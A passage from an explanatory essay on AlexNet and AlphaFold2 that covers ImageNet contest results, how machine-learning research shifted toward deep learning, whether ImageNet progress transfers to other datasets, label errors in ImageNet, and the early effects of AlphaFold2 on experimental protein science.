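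It is less clear that little money was at stake. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold2's value was "pretty small", though he admitted he did not know what it was good for. But AlQuraishi, in a passage quoted in Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 "What just happened?"* (2018), called it an indictment of the big drug companies that an outsider had beaten them on a problem worth far more to them than to DeepMind's parent company. If he was right, a valuable problem went without serious investment for years, and Christiano's second rule failed. Yudkowsky argues that such neglect is common, and that breakthroughs often come from places where few people thought to invest.

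AlphaFold2 is some evidence against Christiano's view, though weaker evidence than the number of competitors suggests. It would be stronger if he had said beforehand how crowded he thought the field was. Both men explained the case afterward, and their theories were flexible enough to let them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree on one forecast that could test their views against each other. In the comments on the first transcript, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano settled on about 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had thought it at least twice as likely, but a single event that both considered improbable is modest evidence.

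### What people had expected

Protein researchers' beliefs changed abruptly in 2020. The doctoral student who reported on the conference for Blopig, the Oxford group's blog, had chosen to research structure prediction because solving it seemed likely to take many laboratories several more years. Within three days of the announcement, the student was considering a new topic.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, were less surprised. From early 2019 they put the chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031 at more than 80 per cent. They probably did not expect it as early as 2020, but their forecast covered twelve years, so it is weak evidence about whether they foresaw a jump.

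After AlphaFold2, forecasters may have overcorrected. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) records a 90 per cent forecast that DeepMind or a sister company would win in 2022. Neither won because DeepMind did not enter, so the forecasters had misjudged the company's plans rather than its technology. Metaculus did not exist in 2012, so there is no similar record for AlexNet.

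The two results also changed different beliefs. AlexNet persuaded vision researchers to adopt a method that most of them had rejected. Protein researchers had already made that change. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* traces the field's nearest equivalent to AlexNet to a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu, which first showed that deep learning could make a real difference to structure prediction. By 2020 the leading groups were all using neural networks. AlphaFold2 changed their minds about how soon the problem would be solved and who would solve it.

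## How did machine learning research change after 2012?

Deep networks became the standard approach at ILSVRC within a year of AlexNet's win. According to Dotan and Milli, no team used one in 2010 or 2011, and one team of six did in 2012. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014. The contest also drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined.

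*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' slides from the final year, lists the number of entries and the winning error for every year. The errors below are for systems trained only on the supplied images.

| Year | Entries, all tasks | Use of deep networks | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
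| 2010 | 35 | None | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 15 | None | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 29 | One team of six | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 81 | Vast majority | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 123 | Nearly all | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 157 | Not reported | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | 172 | Not reported | 3.0% | 17% |
| 2017 | 115 | Not reported | 2.3% | 25% |

The winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut the previous year's error by a larger proportion than AlexNet had. Much of the gain came from deeper networks and new ways of connecting their layers. *Academic competitions* (2023) lists residual connections, which let information skip past layers, among the lasting contributions of the contest's entrants. The last winner's paper, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), reports an error of 2.251 per cent.

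Some of the teams that lost to AlexNet quickly switched to neural networks. The Oxford team used hand-designed features in 2012 and had an error of 27.0 per cent. In 2014 it entered neural networks with up to 19 layers and came second with an error of 7.3 per cent.

The change took longer in object detection, where programs had to find and name every object in a picture. The 2013 winner still used hand-designed colour features to find objects, and added a convolutional network only to rescore the results. Average precision, the task's main measure, rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.44 in 2014 and 0.73 in 2017.

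### New conferences and new employers

In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) for research on deep learning. Within a few years it was one of the three most influential machine-learning conferences, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026). The other two, ICML and NeurIPS, date from the 1980s.

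The older conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, became more like the newer one, ICLR. Bao and colleagues picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and compared how often ICLR's words appeared at ICML and NeurIPS in the same year. The difference from ICLR shrank over the following decade. Reviewers may have come to prefer deep learning, or researchers may have sent similar papers to all three conferences.

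Companies hired many of the leading researchers. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and recruited Hinton from academia. In March 2013, Google bought the small company that Hinton had set up with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who also joined Google. Facebook hired LeCun that year to start a research laboratory, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, by Koch and Peterson's figures, while the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research.

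Research also needed far more computing power. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. Nvidia, which makes GPUs, reports that they became widely used in ILSVRC after 2012.

Deep learning also spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total output in all four broad domains of science. The number using linear or logistic regression, which researchers often use to learn how one factor relates to another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than the total.

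### What happened to researchers who kept to their earlier work

Machine-learning researchers who had built careers on other methods had to decide how far to shift toward deep learning. Bao and colleagues studied 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at the two conferences from 2003 to 2022. On average, these people had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

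The study measures persistence by how closely a researcher's new papers resemble their old ones. A language model called SPECTER2 turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Bao and colleagues compared each researcher's papers from a given year with all of that person's earlier papers at the two conferences. A small set of papers tends to look unlike a much larger one, so they drew random samples to make the sets equal in size, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The average score was 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score reflects methods as well as topics, so someone who applied deep learning to an old problem would get a lower score.

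For impact, they ranked each paper by citations against the others from the same conference and year, on a scale from 0 to 100, then averaged the ranks of each person's papers for the year. They estimated the link with this model:

impact = β<sub>1</sub> × persistence + β<sub>2</sub> × persistence × after + controls + α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + error

The variable "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The term α<sub>i</sub> is a constant for each researcher and γ<sub>t</sub> is a constant for each year, so the model compares a researcher's more persistent years with the same person's less persistent ones. The model also controls for the previous year's performance and the number, status and familiarity of the co-authors.

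Before 2013, persistence had almost no association with impact (β<sub>1</sub> = −0.002). From 2013 on, ten more points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower (β<sub>2</sub> = −0.177). The same increase was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year.

These effects are modest, and the whole model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in impact. The penalty also applies to the average paper, not to a researcher's total. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each person's number of papers by their average rank, the product still rose with persistence, so someone who wanted the largest total could reasonably have persisted.

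The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, reaching −0.276 in 2022. Researchers therefore had several years to change direction before their citations suffered much.

### Who adapted slowly

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers and long-standing teams adapted more slowly. "Successful" here mainly means prolific. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while persistence differed by only about 1.5 points between researchers with the least and most cited work. Researchers also adapted less when they worked in larger teams or with familiar co-authors.

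This part of the study is weaker evidence about resistance to deep learning than it may seem. The model covers all 20 years and again compares each researcher with themselves over time, so it mainly shows that researchers stayed closer to their earlier work after a productive year. Some researchers who stayed close to their earlier work were also already working on neural networks, so they weren't resisting deep learning. Researchers whose earlier work was slightly closer than average to deep learning published 1.65 papers a year after 2013, compared with 1.50 for those slightly further away.

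### Checks against other explanations

Perhaps the figures reflect who left the two conferences, or which topics went out of fashion, rather than persistence itself. Bao and colleagues tested these and other possibilities:

| Possible problem | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers who left are missing from the data | Assume leavers kept their earlier level of impact | Penalty slightly larger (−0.193) |
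| Researchers who left are missing from the data | Assume leavers had no impact at all | Penalty disappears |
| Persistent people worked on declining topics | Rank papers only against others on the same topic that year | Penalty about a fifth smaller |
| Persistent people already differed before 2013 | Match 926 pairs with similar earlier careers | Impact about one point lower, which could be chance; 0.84 more papers a year |
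| The persistence score is misleading | Use only the last five years of papers, or a simpler model of topics | Similar penalty |

The second test assumes the worst, which Bao and colleagues think is unrealistic because people elsewhere kept citing the leavers' older papers, though less than those of people who stayed. Most of the leavers had published little, and persistence before 2013 didn't predict who would leave. The matched-pairs test is a bigger reason for caution because it doesn't confirm the penalty. However, it gives each person a single label for the whole decade, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

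The link with output depends more on the method. A difference of one standard deviation in persistence was associated with roughly 0.4 more papers a year on the main measure, but only 0.08 more on the simpler one. Larger sets of papers may look more alike because averaging smooths out their differences, which would automatically give prolific people higher scores.

Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that persistence caused lower impact. The people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred best, in which case others could not have expected the same impact from moving. The study's citation measure also can't distinguish better papers from papers that suited the prevailing taste at the two conferences.

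### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson see the same shift as part of a longer history in which benchmarks first gave AI researchers a way to settle disputes and then narrowed what counted as good work. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, officials and executives, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

By one account, early AI was a set of rival camps with no agreed way to decide who was right. John McCarthy thought reasoning by formal logic was the key to intelligence, while Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many specialised parts working together. Both camps demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and success on these rarely carried over to harder problems.

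The speech contests that DARPA began in 1987 produced clearer answers. In the first, a Carnegie Mellon University program that followed hand-written rules competed with a statistical program from the company BBN. BBN's program used a hidden Markov model, which calculates which words most probably produced a recorded sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's program got slightly more words right. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical method won decisively.

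For the next two decades, several methods remained competitive, including support vector machines, decision trees and Bayesian models. Since none was far ahead in accuracy, researchers also cared about other qualities. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Tables that report only accuracy have since largely replaced these plots.

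In Koch and Peterson's data, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share of papers shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

Their explanation is partly about careers. If researchers need a record score to publish in a good venue, the safest plan is to take the best existing network and change it slightly. Companies had a similar incentive, because adding data and computing power reliably raised scores. A scientist at Apple told them that the gains might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes the same case and adds that deep learning made benchmarks more important, because large networks are hard to understand and reviewers had little besides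 the score to judge them by.

Some researchers objected to this. Accepting an award at NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why its methods worked. LeCun replied that avoiding working methods just because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

The paper counts are good evidence that researchers concentrated on deep learning, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks caused this or that better ideas lost out. The counts would look the same if deep networks were the best tool for most of the problems people wanted to solve. Koch and Peterson themselves give much of the credit to larger datasets, faster chips and company money.

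They also exaggerate how narrow the research became when they write that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021. AlphaFold2, from 2020, used attention, which was already common, but its triangle updates and structure module were new. Still, *Position* (2026) cites evidence that supports their worry that researchers chase benchmark scores. Which method scores best often depends on the test set, and scores from different training runs of the same system can differ by more than a reported gain.

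### Shared tests also let outsiders win

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks, including that they favour big companies, but calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". Benchmarks gave unpopular methods a chance that peer review often didn't. BBN's statistical program beat the approach linguists favoured, and AlexNet won around the time vision reviewers were rejecting LeCun's paper for using neural networks.

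Newcomers did well in the 2013 contest too. The winner, Clarifai, was a start-up whose entry listed only Matthew Zeiler. Andrew Howard, who entered through his own consulting firm, came fourth with an error rate of 13.6 per cent, well below AlexNet's.

Both sides can be right, because how open a benchmark is depends on what it costs to compete. AlexNet's team needed two gaming graphics cards. Once the computing used by leading systems was growing about elevenfold each year, outsiders could still enter a contest but were less likely to be able to afford a winning system. Bao and colleagues' study offers mixed evidence, because less prolific researchers moved further towards new work but were also more likely to disappear from the leading conferences.

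### How much did AlexNet cause?

Much of what deep learning needed was available before October 2012. Koch and Peterson trace the hardware breakthrough to 2007, when Andrew Ng and his students showed that Nvidia's GPUs could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. By October 2012, the Swiss group at IDSIA had already won image contests with networks trained on GPUs, and Google Brain had existed for a year.

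Speech recognition is the strongest evidence that deep learning would have spread even without AlexNet. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that using a deep network as one part of a hidden Markov system had cut the word error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, a reduction of about a third. AlexNet made a similar improvement a year later, when its error rate was 36 per cent lower than that of the previous ImageNet winner.

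Andrew Gordon Wilson credits benchmarks with changing minds, and says in Goldblum and colleagues that without benchmarks the field might not have embraced deep learning "even now". That seems too strong for ImageNet alone, since speech researchers were making progress with deep networks without it. It is more plausible for benchmarks in general, because speech researchers also had a shared test to show their gains.

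The dates don't show whether AlexNet caused these changes. The surge in papers from 2013 is consistent with AlexNet having caused it, but cheaper computing and the speech results could have produced a surge at about the same time. Citation patterns changed more slowly. If one contest had changed machine learning all at once, persistent researchers should have lost citations almost immediately, but in Bao and colleagues' data they did not.

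AlexNet's effect is clearest in computer vision, where rival teams abandoned their own methods within a year or two and many built directly on its design. Another team would probably have produced a comparable result within a few years, since GPUs, ImageNet and similar networks already existed. AlexNet most likely made the shift to neural networks earlier and more sudden in vision, while in speech recognition that shift had already begun.

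## Did progress on ImageNet carry over to other images and tasks?

At the workshop on the 2012 ILSVRC results, vision researchers argued about how much AlexNet's win meant. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) says the central question was how far the result would extend to the detection task in PASCAL VOC, an older contest. Programs doing this task had to draw a box around every object. Scores had risen slowly from 2010 to 2012, mostly through combinations of existing methods. Jitendra Malik, the sceptic who had suggested ImageNet as a test of neural networks, was one of Girshick's co-authors.

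### Object detection with AlexNet's features

Their system, R-CNN, used AlexNet's design almost unchanged. A separate program proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region into a square and ran it through the network, which turned it into 4,096 numbers. A linear support vector machine for each category used those numbers to score the region, and R-CNN discarded any region that overlapped too much with a higher-scoring one.

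PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network, so the team first trained it on ILSVRC's 1.2 million photographs. They then continued training it on regions from PASCAL pictures, a step called fine-tuning.

The contest's score is mean average precision. Average precision is roughly the share of a program's boxes that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser confidence cut-offs, and the mean is taken over the categories. On the 2010 test pictures, the scores were:

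| System | Features | Mean average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deformable part model | Hand-designed | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam system | Hand-designed, same proposed regions as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous best | Hand-designed, plus information about the rest of the scene | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | Learned | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a final adjustment of the boxes | Learned | 53.7% |

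The Amsterdam system is the fairest comparison because it started from the same regions as R-CNN. R-CNN beat it by 15 points even without adjusting the boxes, so most of the gain probably came from the learned features.

Tests on the 2007 pictures show how much of this came from ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, when its network had learned only from ImageNet photographs, R-CNN scored 46.2 per cent, against 33.7 for the deformable part model. Fine-tuning raised the score to 54.2, and adjusting the boxes raised it to 58.5. Replacing AlexNet's design with a 16-layer network from the 2014 contest raised it to 66.0.

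But using a deep network did not guarantee a good result. Another group trained one to predict the boxes directly, and it scored only 30.5 per cent on the 2007 pictures.

### What has to hold for a higher score to mean better recognition

R-CNN answered the workshop's question for one task. To conclude that a gain on ImageNet is progress in image recognition generally, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, researchers need three inferences, each with its own conditions:

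| Inference | Claim | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation | The system would score about the same on new images of the same kind | The test images are numerous, come at random from one source and had no influence on the system |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other image-recognition benchmarks | Performance is stable across other images and categories, and different scoring rules give consistent results |
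| Conceptualisation | The score reflects the ability to recognise what is in an image | The task, the categories and the scoring rule capture what people mean by image recognition |

If one of these inferences fails, the argument fails or at least needs a weaker conclusion. For example, a benchmark might rank systems correctly while its percentages mean little outside the test.

### A second test set made the same way

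By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing networks on the same 50,000 validation images. They might have gradually fitted their designs to those images, which would undermine the first inference.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested networks on 10,000 new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed ImageNet's original procedure, searching the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period and hiring Mechanical Turk workers to check them. Every network did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the best network's fell from 82.9 to 72.2.

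But the networks stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line fits their scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that was ten points better than another on the old images was therefore about 11 points better on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their networks to the old images, the later networks should have gained less on the new ones. (Re-use could still have inflated every network's score by the same amount, which this test cannot detect.)

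Recht and colleagues suspected that their images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the test set, which differed in how many workers had agreed that each picture showed its category:

| Version | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement on every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
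| The images with the most agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team checked all three versions by hand and removed wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. That is about the gap between the worst and best networks the team tested from the years after AlexNet.

The first version was much harder than the original test set, which is odd because workers agreed on the original images slightly less often (71 per cent). In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trace much of the drop in accuracy to how Recht's team matched the new images to the originals. The team had only about ten votes for many of the images, so an ambiguous picture could score high agreement by chance and get into the test set. Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.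 *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the larger share of new pictures that show several objects.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder or more ambiguous pictures, not from overfitting. This gives us more reason to trust the ranking of the networks, but also means that a score such as 83 per cent depends heavily on how the organisers chose the pictures.

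### Do better ImageNet networks do better on other datasets?

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 datasets besides ImageNet, including pictures of food, birds, cars and indoor scenes. All the networks were more accurate than AlexNet, with top-1 accuracies on ImageNet between 71.6 and 80.8 per cent. Because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, the team converted each accuracy *p* to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

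They used each network in three ways and measured how closely its accuracy on the new datasets followed its accuracy on ImageNet:

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Keep its ImageNet features and train a simple classifier on them | 0.99 |
| Fine-tune the whole network on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Train the same design from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

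The last figure covers both large and small datasets. The correlation was 0.86 on the larger ones, but on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images it was only 0.29, which could be due to chance.

Good network designs carried over to other datasets more reliably than the features the networks learned from ImageNet. The 0.99 correlation appeared only when Kornblith and colleagues trained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings. It disappeared with the publicly released versions, because some developers had used settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point but made the features much worse for other datasets. On cars and aircraft, ImageNet training hardly helped. The best network identified 93.3 per cent of cars correctly with it and 92.7 per cent without it.

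Kornblith later worked on a study that reached a less encouraging result. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs of 2022, on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. For the networks above 70 per cent on ImageNet, they estimated how much a better ImageNet score helped:

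| Task | Gain for every ten points on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| Locating proteins in microscope images of cells | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

These estimates are imprecise because the networks' results scatter widely around the trend. The satellite task also left little room for improvement, since every network above 60 per cent on ImageNet got more than 98.5 per cent right. But that doesn't explain the eye-disease result, because Fang and colleagues raised their scores on that task by varying the training images more, and the winner of a public competition did better still. For cassava leaves, another competition winner got 89.4 per cent with MobileNet, a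 small network for phones, and 89.5 per cent with a network that did much better on ImageNet.

The two studies probably got different results because their images came from different sources. All 12 of Kornblith's earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, while the six practical ones did not. Fang and colleagues found that dataset size and the number of categories could not explain the difference. When they repeated part of the earlier study with their own methods, they again found a strong link.

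Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a poor guide to absolute scores on other benchmarks but a good guide to how systems rank on them. Results on the practical datasets suggest that even the ranking is much less reliable for images unlike those on the web. The evidence is still fairly favorable to AlexNet, because scores on the practical tasks rose with ImageNet accuracy across the whole range of networks, and the ImageNet progress that brought little improvement on those tasks came mainly after 2014.

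Larger, newer models still have this problem. Meta trained DINOv3, a family of vision models from 2025, on a huge collection of unlabelled images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that it nearly matched the best specialised model at recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays, but did much worse than specialised models on microscope slides of tissue. The larger versions were not consistently better than the smaller ones.

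### Chairs on their sides

Photographs on the web usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where people expect one. A network can score well by learning these patterns along with the chair. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set without them. Mechanical Turk workers photographed household objects at home, and an app told them which of four kinds of room, 50 object rotations and three camera viewpoints to use, all chosen at random. The final set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object.

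ImageNet includes 113 of those kinds. On these, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed large.

ObjectNet's pictures were easier than ImageNet's in some respects, since most objects were near the centre with little in front of them. But *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the networks whole, cluttered scenes instead of only the part showing the object. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty choosing among several objects rather than the unusual angles.

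More recent models have improved a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points on ObjectNet over the previous version. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, and Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images. The paper's counts imply that both models gave the expected answer for about 58 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures in shared categories and about 60 per cent of the pictures in Recht's test set. The comparison is rough and the categories differ, but ObjectNet no longer seems much harder for such models than a test built the way ImageNet was.

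### Did the networks recognise shapes or textures?

People recognise objects mainly by shape. To find out whether networks do too, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks had to put each picture into one of 16 categories. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

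| | Answers that matched the shape |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 17.2% |

The three later networks were much more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet but less like people on this test. A network can do well on ImageNet without using much information about overall shape. A modified network that could use only patches 33 pixels wide, and not how they fit together, had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary version.

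The training images seem to matter more than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of random paintings, so texture no longer helped identify the object. After training on these images, ResNet-50 relied on shape rather than texture in 81 per cent of its answers, up from 22 per cent. Training it on both the repainted and original images, then fine-tuning it on the originals, also raised its object-detection score on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

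Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). In the mixed pictures, the borrowed texture also filled the background, which gave the networks more of it to respond to. The people also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, an older-style ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

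The second experiment is good evidence that the network needed more than texture, because shuffling preserves the texture. But in both experiments these networks depended on different information than people do, and better training reduced the difference. With a modern training method, the same ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

Training with language may also help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary networks still relied mainly on texture, while those that also learned from language relied more on shape. Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern with toys, drawings and other imitations of objects. Compared with its accuracy on all single-object pictures, GPT-5.4 scored 2 percentage points lower on these imitations and DINOv3 scored 7 points lower. DINOv3 was still more accurate on them, at 82 per cent against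 76 for GPT-5.4.

### The human score of 5.1 per cent

From 2015, companies and journalists often said that computers had become better than people at recognising images. The human error rate in this comparison came from Russakovsky and colleagues' paper on the contest. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent. The best network of 2014 had an error of 6.8 per cent on the same images. In early 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94 per cent on the full test set and said that this surpassed human performance.

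With 1,500 images, chance could move the annotator's score by about a percentage point in either direction, so 4.94 and 5.1 per cent were effectively tied. The choice of annotator mattered much more, as a second one, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0 per cent on a smaller sample.

The test also suited networks. With 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories, people made mistakes because they didn't know a breed or had forgotten that a category existed. Such mistakes are weak evidence of how well people recognise ordinary objects. Later contest winners clearly beat 5.1 per cent, with an error of 2.3 per cent in 2017, but only on pictures like ImageNet's. On Recht and colleagues' new images, the best network's top-5 error rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. They didn't test people on those images, but they also recreated a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, in the same way. The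 new CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for the networks were not significantly harder for people.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect system would lose points on ImageNet because some labels are wrong or incomplete. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation images, allowing several labels per image. They estimated that this removed more than half of the labelling mistakes. Networks that scored higher on the old labels still tended to score higher on the new ones, but this correlation had weakened over time. By 2020, the best networks' answers matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

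Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images again in 2026, with seven trained annotators and suggestions from AI models. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. About 12 per cent have a wrong label, including 3.8 per cent that show nothing from the 1,000 categories.

This is far more than the five wrong labels in 1,500 that Russakovsky and colleagues found in the test set. The 2026 team was stricter. For example, it corrected one snake's species after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist. It also ignored objects that people would not notice at first glance, so it may have rejected some original labels for tiny objects in the background. The annotators weren't experts on wildlife, and the 12 per cent surely includes some of their own mistakes.

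The new labels help some models much more than others. In this table, the last column covers images that show one category, but not the one on the original label:

| Model | Accuracy with original labels | With new labels | Where the two disagree, with new labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
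| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

EVA-02's score on the original labels is suspiciously high. The annotators accepted 91.4 per cent of those labels, excluding images with no valid category, so a system that never repeated a rejected label could score at most 91.4 per cent. EVA-02 almost reached that figure even though it also made mistakes on images with accepted labels. By Volkov and colleagues' counts, it must have repeated at least a third of the rejected labels, which raised its score. It presumably learned the same labelling habits from the training images.

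The same problem makes general-purpose models look worse than they are. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 categories, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 13.7 points below EVA-02 with the original labels and 7.7 points below it with the new ones. The team then rechecked images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, showing annotators the competing answers without their sources. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

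## How did protein research change after AlphaFold2?

Most biologists who wanted a structure from AlphaFold2 only had to look it up in a free database, whereas vision researchers who wanted to build on AlexNet had to train their own network. DeepMind ran AlphaFold2 for the biologists and built the database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a research organisation that European governments fund.

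DeepMind's first release of AlphaFold2 predictions, in July 2021, held about 365,000 structures and covered almost every human protein (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). DeepMind added 560,000 that December. In July 2022 it published more than 200 million predictions, covering nearly all proteins with a known sequence. By November 2025 the number of predicted structures had passed 240 million (Fortune, 2025). Solving a single structure by experiment could cost $100,000 or more.

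DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons, and it also left out very short and very long chains. The predictions vary in quality, and each comes with pLDDT confidence scores. A score of 70 or more usually means the backbone is reliable. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) found that, in a sample of 530,495 well-documented proteins, an average of 87 per cent of a protein's amino acids reached that score.

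In 2024 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. David Baker, whose group had been the runner-up at CASP14, received the other half for designing proteins by computer. The prize came only four years after the contest, which shows how important chemists thought the result was. Several economists and other researchers have since tried to measure what AlphaFold2 changed.

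### Laboratories kept solving structures by experiment

Free predictions haven't put many crystallographers out of work so far. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the PDB between 2017 and early 2024. After removing near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus, they had 61,638. Laboratories deposited them at about the same rate after July 2021 as before, or slightly faster.

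Over 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of the period used measurements that researchers had made after AlphaFold2's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers on experimental structures at a similar rate.

Nor did laboratories as a whole turn to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. That would have lowered the average pLDDT of the proteins they solved, which fell by only about one point. (Hill and Stein mention a study by Jerry Qian that did find a shift of this kind within narrow classes of protein, away from those with an average pLDDT above 90.)

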